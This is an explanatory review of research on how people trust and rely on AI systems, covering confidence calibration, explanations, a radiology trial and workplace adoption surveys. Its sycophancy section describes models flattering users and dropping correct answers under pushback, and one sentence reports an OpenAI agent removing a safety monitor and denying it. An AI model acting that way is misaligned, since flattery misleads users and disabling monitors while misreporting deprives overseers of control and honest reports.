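METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment from November that measured results rather than impressions. The researchers randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment shows that the newer model was more useful, but not how much either model helped.

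None of these later results shows whether developers still misjudge AI's effect as badly as they did in early 2025. When METR published its survey in May 2026, it knew of no study other than its own first trial that had compared perceived and measured effects in the same people.

### Can people learn to judge themselves better?

Showing people how good they really are at a task might improve how they rely on AI. In *Knowing About Knowing*, about half the participants worked through four practice questions between two sets of six. When they got one wrong, they saw the correct answer and an explanation of their mistake. Among the 87 people who misjudged their first score and then received this tutorial, the average error in their score estimates fell from 1.67 to 1.14 questions.

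Their reliance did not clearly improve. People who had overrated themselves went from 46% to 51% right, a change that could be due to chance. People who had underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%, and they became worse at both accepting correct advice and resisting wrong advice. The researchers suggest that these people came to feel superior to the AI because they learned how well they had done.

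Luck could explain much of both changes. Many of the people who underrated themselves had probably done unusually well on the first six questions, and many of those who overrated themselves had probably done unusually badly. Both groups' scores would tend to move towards the average on new questions, even without a tutorial. Across all participants, people who had taken the tutorial did not do significantly better on the second set than people who had not.

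Koch cites a 2024 study by Ma and colleagues in which people whose confidence in themselves better matched their ability relied on AI more rationally and made better decisions with it. In a 2025 study by von Zahn and colleagues, explanations that made clear how a person's reasoning differed from the AI's helped people judge their own abilities and decide what to delegate.

An organisation that wants to give employees feedback on their accuracy needs enough cases to measure it. Suppose a loan officer is right 70% of the time when working alone. In a sample of 20 past loans, their score could easily fall between 50% and 90%, so it would not show whether they were more accurate than a model that is right 80% of the time. With 200 loans, the likely range would be about 64% to 76%.

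A loan officer who knows their overall accuracy must still learn when to follow the AI in individual cases. If the officer has five levels of confidence and the AI reports 20, they have 100 combinations to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows mathematically that this becomes easier when the two kinds of confidence are aligned. For loans, this would mean that applicants are never less likely to repay when either the officer or the AI is more confident that they will. The officer then needs to learn only five cut-offs, the minimum AI confidence that justifies a loan at each level of their own confidence.

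The researchers measure regret, the total value lost during learning compared with making the best choice every time. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, regret in the hardest cases grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret to around √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI confidence levels.

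This result assumes that the learner always finds out the right answer afterwards. A loan officer who refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so an officer who wrongly refuses many good customers could remain confident in their own judgement for years.

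## How the system's own manner shapes trust

An AI system's output usually comes with cues about how far to trust it. A lending model may report that an applicant is 90% likely to repay. A language model that summarises the application may hedge, explain its reasoning, write at length, sound friendly or agree with what the loan officer has already said. Some of these cues help the officer tell right outputs from wrong ones, while others only make the output more convincing.

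### What a confidence score means

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. The system is overconfident, with a calibration error of 20 percentage points at that level. To get one figure for a whole system, researchers group its answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

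Expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

If the same system also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 are right, confidence matches accuracy for that group. The overall error is then only (100/400 × 20) + (300/400 × 0), or 5 points, but all of it comes from the answers that people are most likely to accept without checking.

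Developers can often correct the scores without changing the answers much. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, did this for a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay. They used isotonic regression, which adjusts each score to match how often the predicted outcome occurred at similar scores in past data. Calibration error fell from 6.4 points to 0.6, while accuracy barely changed from 80.5%.

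Calibrated scores can be useless for deciding which outputs to check. If a lending model is right on 160 of 200 loans and reports 80% confidence for every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish one loan from another. An equally accurate model might report 95% for 100 of the loans and be right on 95, and report 65% for the other 100 and be right on 65. The lower-scored half then contains 35 of the 40 errors, so a loan officer would know to check those loans first.

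The officer also needs information the model lacks. In a yes-or-no decision, a recommendation with a 65% chance of being right is still the better bet for someone who has only the model's data. Checking it helps if the officer can find, say, a letter from a new employer that was not in that data. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the model's performance. This was not enough to improve joint decisions, which also depended on whether the person knew enough to make up for the model's errors.

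### How people read probabilities

People may not take a probability at face value. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice from behavioural economics, they treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Nizri and colleagues used its standard formula, where p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight people give it:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

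With γ = 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. The researchers therefore tried displaying numbers more extreme than the true ones, such as showing a real 79% chance as roughly 90%.

In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts from one of five versions of a system and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, people judged loan applications. In both, decisions followed the forecasts most closely when the researchers had calibrated the scores and then adjusted them for how people read probabilities, rather than only calibrating them. Participants reported about the same trust in every version, although their behaviour differed.

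People who follow a forecast more closely don't necessarily make better decisions, and the adjustment gives them a false number. A bank, for example, would show its officers 90% for loans that borrowers repay 79% of the time. Nizri and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which found that exaggerating an AI's confidence can improve people's final accuracy. Such exaggeration should help where people would otherwise ignore good advice, but it would make decisions worse where they already accept too much advice.

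### Learning to correct a misleading score

People can also learn from experience what a system's confidence scores indicate about its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds each. In every round, participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw which colour an AI had supposedly judged more numerous and how confident it was, and decided whether the AI was right. They were told the answer immediately. There were in fact equal numbers of each colour, so only the confidence score could help them decide.

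The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the task, but the relationship between its confidence scores and its accuracy differed. In the reversed version, it was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence.

| AI's confidence scores | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
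| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for over- and underconfidence. The reversed scores were much harder to learn to use, and 44% of the people who saw them had still not done so by the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then

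log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the average starting values (b = 0.60 and w = 0.69), a person reads a stated 50% as 65% and a stated 90% as 89%. After each round, the person adjusts both values in proportion to how wrong they were. If the AI is wrong after reporting 90% and the person's learning rate is 0.1, they will read the next 90% as about 83%. When the scores were reversed, people had to lower w below zero, treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was likely to be wrong. Those who failed to do this ended up with w near zero and in effect ignored the scores.

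Few workplaces offer such good conditions for learning. The participants learned within seconds whether the AI was right, whereas a loan can take years to go bad and a refused loan gives no feedback. They also saw about 25 errors in 50 rounds. A loan officer using a system that is right 95% of the time would see two or three in 50 decisions. The scores were unusually informative too, since someone who used them perfectly could have told whether the AI was right in 97% of cases. At work, a supplier may also release a new version in which a 90% score corresponds to a different level of accuracy, so that staff must learn how to interpret the scores again.

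In some jobs, workers soon find out whether the system was right. A clerk who matches invoices to payments, for example, may learn the same day that a match was wrong. Where feedback is slower, an organisation can create it by having staff judge past cases with known outcomes. It can also measure how well the system's confidence scores are calibrated and correct them before anyone sees them.

### Hedging and length

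Language models usually answer without giving a confidence score, so readers judge the model's confidence from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these impressions with the model's internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they measured this confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For short answers, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

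The 301 participants read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the internal figure. Many of the questions were too hard for people without specialist knowledge, so participants had to rely mostly on the text. They tended to overestimate accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

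The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with low, medium or high confidence, in three lengths. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and their discernment improved. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all since replaced, and the researchers deliberately chose many questions on which the models were unsure. The exact size of the overestimate is therefore a poor guide to current systems in ordinary use. But the improvement came from information that was already in the models and normally missing from their answers.

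Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's 2024 Microsoft review of about 50 papers, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance without eliminating it. Participants answered more accurately but took longer and had less confidence in the system. A company that judges an assistant by speed and satisfaction could easily conclude that the hedges made it worse.

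Hedging also has to vary with the risk of error. An assistant that adds "please verify this" to every answer has the same problem as the lending model that reports 80% for every loan. Some systems mark individual words instead. In one experiment in the Microsoft review, highlighting words to which the model had assigned a low probability more than doubled people's accuracy in researching cars, especially where the model had made an error. In another, the same kind of highlighting did not help programmers, who worked faster and wrote better code when the highlights marked the parts most likely to need editing. Programmers want to know where the code will need changing, and a model can assign a low probability to a variable's name even when the code is correct. The usefulness of traffic-light warnings, which sort outputs into a few colours, also depends on what the colours predict.

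### When explanations help people check

An explanation improves reliance if it makes a wrong output easier to recognise. Passi and colleagues give the example of a maze. If an AI system's output is only that a path exists between entrance and exit, the user must solve the maze to check. If the system draws the path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall.

An explanation of a loan summary could work in the same way by pointing to the line in the bank statement that gives the applicant's income. In the earlier example of a highly accurate system, a ten-minute check saved only three minutes on average, so it was not worthwhile. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute, the check becomes worthwhile again. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues that support this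 account. In those studies, explanations could reduce overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more often when good performance earned more.

The Microsoft review describes several explanations designed to help people check AI output. In one study, criticisms that an AI wrote of its own summaries helped people find 50% more mistakes. In another, people agreed with 47% of wrong outputs when they also saw relevant background information and 61% when they didn't. In a fact-checking study, showing people arguments for and against a claim raised their accuracy by about 20% when a one-sided explanation would have been wrong.

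Many explanations list the factors that most influenced the output, or show similar past cases, without making the output easier to check. A loan officer who learns that income and credit history drove a recommendation still doesn't know whether the model read the income correctly. In a study of 274 people, Casolin and colleagues compared both kinds of explanation, and a combination of them, with advice that had no explanation. None of the explanations improved reliance. Those that included similar cases seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand, but were associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

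Casolin and colleagues report that in a hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people accepted more of the correct advice when they saw which words had influenced the AI, but became no better at rejecting wrong advice. Showing those words would be useful where staff reject too much advice, but it would not protect against the system's errors.

An explanation may also misdescribe how the system reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility to readers, its usefulness for their purpose and its faithfulness to the model's computation. A language model can write a sensible justification for a refusal that depended on something else, such as the applicant's postcode, and the officer may then feel sure of the decision for a reason that played no part in it.

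Which of these qualities matters most depends on the task. The officer checking an income figure needs a correct reference to the bank statement, however the model found the number. But the bank needs a faithful explanation to find out whether a model treats applicants unfairly.

### A trial of explanations in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 US radiologists that compared three formats of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

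| AI output | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was also correct.

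Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge when to follow the AI. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted far fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw the list. But those who saw only a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation, resisted wrong advice about equally well. The advantage of reasoning over a bare diagnosis therefore seems to be that radiologists followed correct advice slightly more often and received better advice to begin with, because asking GPT-4 to reason had made it more accurate.

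The researchers tried to separate these effects. Step-by-step reasoning still did best when they adjusted for whether the AI was right. They found no significant benefit from it when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all were wrong, but this excluded the cases where the formats differed most. The trial is good evidence that the reasoning and diagnosis together helped, and weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improved discernment.

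The list did worst, even though doctors routinely compare several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so the reader stops considering others. Length does not explain the result, because the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step explanations 189. Radiologists also rated the formats as similarly helpful, so a hospital would probably not have found the difference by asking its staff which they preferred.

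### Why AI systems agree with their users

Language models sometimes tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Training is part of the cause. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of responses, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This rewards accuracy only as far as those people can recognise it.

Suppose raters compare a wrong answer that agrees with the user and a right answer that doesn't. In 20% of comparisons they can check the facts, and they choose the right answer. In the rest, they choose the agreeable answer 70% of the time. The right answer is then chosen in 20% + (80% × 30%) = 44% of comparisons, so training on these choices favours the wrong one. If raters could check the facts in 40% of comparisons, the right answer would be chosen in 58%. Training can favour confident answers in the same way if raters who can't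 check an answer prefer a firm one to an honest "I'm not sure".

In one study of early models, cited in the Microsoft review, more than 90% of a model's answers to philosophical questions matched the views that users had described when introducing themselves. Early models also often apologised and abandoned correct answers when a user asked "Are you sure?", which makes this natural way of checking an answer unreliable. An officer who questions a correct income figure and receives an apology may replace it with a wrong one.

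Sycophancy was still a problem in 2025. That April, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, according to *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on whether models follow their developers' published rules.

An assistant's agreement is dangerous because users can mistake it for independent confirmation. If an officer tells an assistant that an applicant looks sound and then asks for an assessment, the officer may take a favourable answer as a second opinion when it partly repeats their own. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) report that earlier research found people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

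Their own experiment suggests that people want more from an AI than endorsement of their decisions. The researchers measured the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for family. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first appealed to the person's values and recommended the option those values favoured. The second recommended the same option for other reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would rather consult, people chose the third most often, in 40% of cases, about eight percentage points more than the first.

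This preference might make people open to disagreement, but it could also make bad advice more persuasive if the adviser frames it around what they care about. The experiment measured whom people would ask rather than whether they followed the advice. The "opposite" option was opposed to their measured values, which may not have matched the choice they would have made. The preference also weakened when people imagined giving the advisers new tasks. They chose none of the three advisers 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf, compared with 12% for consultation.

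Warmth and agreement are separate cues. A friendly assistant can still tell an officer that an application contains a forged payslip. A friendly tone doesn't indicate whether a summary is accurate, but a user who likes an assistant may be slower to question it. Training on raters' approval can increase both warmth and agreement, because raters may reward a response for being pleasant and for taking the user's side.

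### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Users can ask the model to argue for a view, but it should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it.

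The new text also warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), and equally against one that decides for itself what someone really wants. If a user asks for help with an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret sending it, but the user decides whether to send it. On dependence, the aim is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

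Mowshowitz regrets that the revision removed passages on kindness and loving humanity, which OpenAI treated as style guidance. Prescribing less warmth might reduce unearned trust, but OpenAI now wants style to adapt to what people prefer, which could increase unearned trust because some people prefer flattery.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and less on rules, as Mowshowitz notes. It directs Claude to avoid flattery and to convey neither more nor less confidence than Claude has. It allows dependence that a person would endorse on reflection, such as relying on Claude for working code when they don't want to learn programming.

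These documents state aims, and behaviour can fall well short of them. In February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models to be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. Two months later, it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, although its Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the 2026 version either. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before publishing that version, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

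OpenAI has begun to measure how well its models follow the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a set of tests for this in March, seven months before the revision, so the tests were written for an earlier text.

Even a model that followed its developer's Model Spec perfectly might behave differently at work, because most of the rules are defaults that users and the companies building on the model can change. A bank that tells its assistant to be brief and decisive may remove the hedges its officers need.

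The bank can test its own assistant. It could submit 100 past applications twice, once with a note that the officer is inclined to lend and once with a note that the officer is inclined to refuse. If the recommendation changes for 15 applications, at least 15 of the 200 recommendations must be wrong, whatever the right answers are. Since language models can give different answers to identical requests, the bank should also submit the applications twice with the same note to see how many recommendations change by chance.

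## How trust affects adoption and results in organisations

Whether loan officers use an AI assistant their bank has bought depends on how useful they expect it to be, how their first attempts go, what colleagues and managers do, and who takes the blame for errors.

### From purchase to routine use

Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, describes an employee's decision with a simple model. The employee chooses a, the share of tasks to do with AI, to maximise

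a × B(E, S) − c(a; θ)

The benefit per task (B) rises with the firm's investment in training and in fitting the tool into its work (E), and with how clearly managers explain what AI is for (S). The employee's own cost of experimenting (c) falls as they feel safer that early mistakes won't harm their career (θ).

Suppose the cost of using AI for a share a of tasks is a² ÷ 2θ. The employee's best choice of a is then θ × B. If B is 0.6 and θ is 0.5, that share is 30%. If managers make mistakes less risky and θ rises to 0.8, the share rises to 48% with the same tool. Uptake can therefore change without anyone changing their mind about the AI's accuracy.

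The model leaves out what people learn by trying a tool, which seems to matter a good deal. Makridis followed more than 30,000 US employees in Gallup surveys from 2023 to early 2026. The share using AI several times a week grew from under 10% to over 27%. Since 2024, most of that growth has come from occasional users becoming frequent ones, rather than from new users. This fits the idea that people try AI a few times and then decide whether to keep using it, though better tools or more pressure from managers could produce the same pattern.

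Colleagues can shorten the trial period by showing which tasks suit the tool, but there is more evidence about managers' influence. Employees who thought their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. Employees who received good feedback at work were more likely to say their organisation had such a strategy. Makridis therefore suggests that people infer a strategy more from everyday management than from formal announcements.

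These are correlations, and people who use AI often may pay more attention to what managers say about it. Makridis also works for Gallup, which sells advice on AI adoption.

The same data suggest that pushing people to use AI without explaining why may increase burnout. Frequent use was associated with burnout 0.115 standard deviations higher when there was no clear strategy, but only about 0.04 higher when there was one. The association therefore shrinks almost to zero, although Makridis describes it as tending to reverse. Frequent users with a clear strategy were also more engaged in their work. That advantage fell by about two-thirds when Makridis compared the same people over time, so much of it probably reflected differences between people.

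Cawley (2026) reports in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* that some managers now go beyond encouraging AI use and treat it as an appraisal issue. Compulsory use may be driving some resignations, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned about overreliance on AI as safeguards lag*.

Fear of blame can lead people to follow an AI system or to avoid it. Suppose a loan officer thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is wrong about an applicant. If the officer follows the model and it is wrong, colleagues mostly blame the model, and the officer receives one unit of blame. If the officer overrides the model and is wrong, they receive three. The expected blame is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following the model and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for overriding it. An officer who wants to minimise blame will therefore follow a recommendation they think is probably wrong, and will override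 it only when more than 75% sure. If a bank instead punishes staff for the model's mistakes but never for ignoring it, their safest choice is not to use it.

### How many people use AI at work

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page tracks its polls of US employees and has figures for August 2026. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* has figures for a year earlier.

| US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
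|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% |

AI use is growing quickly, but almost half of employees still use it less than a few times a year or not at all. In technology, 44% of employees use it daily, compared with 8% to 17% in most industries. In August 2026, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI into its practices, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so.

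Figures for businesses are lower than Gallup's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a Census Bureau estimate that 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. Firm size explains part of the difference, because most firms are small, but large firms are more likely to use AI and employ far more people each. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the October data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from last winter, found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

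Comparisons over time need care because the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", which left out tasks such as drafting emails. It now asks about any business function. The share of the largest firms answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to 30% by February 2026, but nobody can tell how much of that rise came from the new wording. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026, all under the broader wording, so the rise to 25.0% is better evidence of growth.

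Other definitions give much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September, though a company can pay for licences that hardly anyone uses. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of the executives' firms actively used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week.

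Nine in ten of those executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Employees were more positive in Gallup's May 2026 figures: 65% of those in organisations with AI thought it had improved their own productivity, though only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. Employees may overestimate their gains, as the software developers in METR's first trial did. Small, real gains for some employees could also be hard to see in a firm's accounts.

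The gains people report are very uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 US adults in the summer of 2026. They found that the 9% of workers who said AI saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. More than half of workers did not use AI regularly. If a bank reports the average time its staff save, that figure may combine large savings by a few enthusiasts with little change for many others.

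### Trusting AI over one's own judgement

In August 2026, Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who used AI and worked at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports how many said they trusted AI more than their own judgement.

| Group | Number surveyed | Trust AI more than their own judgement |
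|---|---|---|
| Executives | 503 | 32.8% |
| Managers | 1,547 | 34.8% |
| Individual contributors (staff who manage nobody) | 2,952 | 16.3% |

The main difference is between people who manage others and those who don't. The gap between executives and managers is small enough to be due to chance.

Brian Elliott, a co-author of the Charter report, suggests that executives must answer many questions quickly and that AI helps them look well informed. Elliott also thinks AI is better at producing summaries for executives than at solving the specific problems individual contributors face. If so, both groups could be judging AI accurately for their own work. In Makridis's data, just over 40% of senior leaders used AI frequently, about twice the share of individual contributors. Frequent use may build trust, but people who already trust AI will also use it more.

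A survey two months earlier by Resume Now, a company that helps people write CVs, seems to show the opposite. Human Resources Director's *No AI takeover* (2026) reports that 97% of the 1,006 employed Americans surveyed rely on human judgement before turning to AI. That figure combines 74% who rely on their own judgement first and 23% who ask colleagues or managers.

Resume Now asked what people consult first, while Charter asked what they trust more. A manager who forms a view, asks an AI system and then adopts its answer would count among Resume Now's 97% and also among the managers in Charter's survey who trust AI over themselves. Resume Now also asked a question closer to Charter's, and 28% of workers said they would follow AI over a coworker if the two disagreed. The figure for Charter's three groups combined is similar, at about 24%, although following AI over a colleague is not the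 same as following it over oneself.

The samples differ too. Charter included only people who use AI at work, whereas 28% of Resume Now's respondents had not been using it a year earlier. Gallup found that 53% of all employees use AI. If we make the rough assumption that 24% of those users trust it over themselves and nobody else does, the share of all employees would be about 13%. That is still well above the 3% in Resume Now's survey who turn to AI first, so the wording of the question probably explains much of the remaining gap.

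Both surveys relied on self-reports. Neither shows whether executives follow AI's advice when they make important decisions, or whether that advice is better than their own judgement. Someone who trusts AI more than themselves may therefore be right to do so.

### Why use is a poor measure of trust

When staff have to use a system, login figures don't show whether they trust it. Executives can also deploy systems they have doubts about. In a survey for the software company SAS, nearly 90% of 2,700 decision-makers said AI agents had some role in decisions at their organisation, but only 66% said they trusted such agents (Semafor, *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds*, 2026).

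Official records also miss hidden use, such as when an officer pastes an application into a personal chatbot account. *Workers are lying less about AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 2,037 working US adults in which 32.5% admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. Low recorded use may therefore mean that people distrust the official tool and prefer another one, or that they like AI but don't want their manager to know.

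Usage records also don't show whether staff check the assistant's output. Suppose two officers each ask for 100 summaries. One compares every income figure with the bank statement and corrects five, while the other forwards all 100 unread. The usage report would show 100 summaries for each. In practice, the second officer may have higher recorded use, because skipping the checks leaves time to produce more summaries.

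Many of the striking figures on this subject come from software vendors. WalkMe, which ran the survey about passing off AI work, sells tools that help employees use other software. Another of its surveys found that 54% of employees had bypassed their company's AI tools to do a task by hand in the past 30 days, and that 33% had not used AI at all. Dallas Express' *Executives Love AI, Workers Don’t* (2026) describes the combined group, roughly 80%, as avoiding or rejecting the technology. But someone who did one task by hand in a month may have chosen sensibly, and the figure would include most careful users.

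ITPro's *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them* reports a similar survey by TeamViewer, another software company. More than 60% of executives said they would trust AI to make decisions without human oversight, compared with about 40% of people in charge of IT. This is consistent with Charter's finding that trust is higher further up an organisation. But the answers surely depend on whether people were thinking of decisions like reordering office supplies or dismissing an employee.

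### The penalty for admitting to AI use

People hide their use of AI partly because others think less of them for it. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) describes four experiments with 4,439 people. Participants expected others to judge them as less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work. People who read about an employee who got help from AI did rate that employee as lazier and less competent than one who got other help.

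The penalty also affected hiring choices. Participants who rarely used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it, while regular users tended to prefer candidates who did. The penalty may therefore weaken as more managers use AI, though the experiments cannot show how quickly. It also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

Across 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. This held for professors grading work and for businesses seeking investment. Saying that a human had revised the AI's output did not remove the effect. But people lost even more trust when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it.

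This gives employees a reason to hide their AI use and risk being found out. Suppose an officer who discloses AI use loses two points of a manager's trust, one who hides it loses none if undiscovered, and one who is found out loses six. On average, hiding it loses less trust than disclosing it as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. If the officer hides it, colleagues who disclose their own use may lose more trust, because disclosure looks unusual.

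Even so, 51% of workers in Resume Now's survey thought people should always disclose AI use, and only 9% thought it was never necessary. This is reasonable, since a reader who knows that AI wrote a summary can check it for invented details. But if the reader then thinks less of the person who disclosed it, that person may not disclose AI use next time. Human Resources Director cites an earlier report that 46% of women who use AI at work worry about negative consequences.

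In most of the experiments, participants judged strangers from a short description. A manager who has seen an officer's work for years has better evidence of competence than a note about AI use, so the penalty may be smaller within established teams. It may be larger where the work is supposed to be personal, such as a reference for a colleague.

### What happened when staff overrode an algorithm

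Field studies give a better idea of how trust affects results, because they record real decisions and their consequences. They examine whether people who override a system have information it lacks or are mistaken. Most concern predictive systems from before generative AI, but the question is still current.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how managers used an algorithm's ratings at 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test of their skills, personality and responses to job situations, and the algorithm rated each one green (best), yellow or red (worst). Managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired someone over a higher-rated applicant.

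The firms mainly wanted workers who would stay, because half left within 99 days and the first weeks were paid training. Introducing the test lengthened new workers' stays by about 15%, according to an early version of the paper.

Hoffman and colleagues studied 91,000 hires by 445 managers and found that, among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Those hires were also no more productive per hour at the firms that measured it. If managers had made exceptions only when they had good private information, such as something they learned in an interview, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. The researchers conclude that many exceptions came from bias or mistaken judgement.

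The study did not randomly assign managers to make exceptions, so other explanations are possible. The data did not include job offers, so if a green applicant turned one down and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, this looked like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. A less attractive workplace might have both more refusals and shorter stays. The researchers tried to limit this problem but could not rule it out.

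In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could override a data-driven tool. On average, their overrides significantly reduced profit. But the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that newer products have little sales history for the tool to learn from, so merchants' knowledge of the market is more useful. For older products, the data already contain most of what merchants know. Banning all overrides because of the average result would therefore have blocked useful ones as well as harmful ones.

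Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tested whether it could tell in advance which overrides of its discount algorithm would help and which would hurt. The algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can override it. The managers know about fashion trends that are hard to put into data, but they set the same discount in every country. If the most profitable discount on a coat is 10% in one country and 40% in another, a manager who chooses 25% for both may be right that the coat needs a discount but still get both prices wrong.

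In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) randomly blocked some of the managers' price changes. They ranked the changes in advance by comparing the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and the algorithm's price.

| Experiment | Overrides the researchers blocked | Effect of blocking them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 products, 12 countries | Only those predicted to do poorly | Profit rose |
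| 650,000 products, 8 countries | All | Revenue fell, with no significant change in profit |
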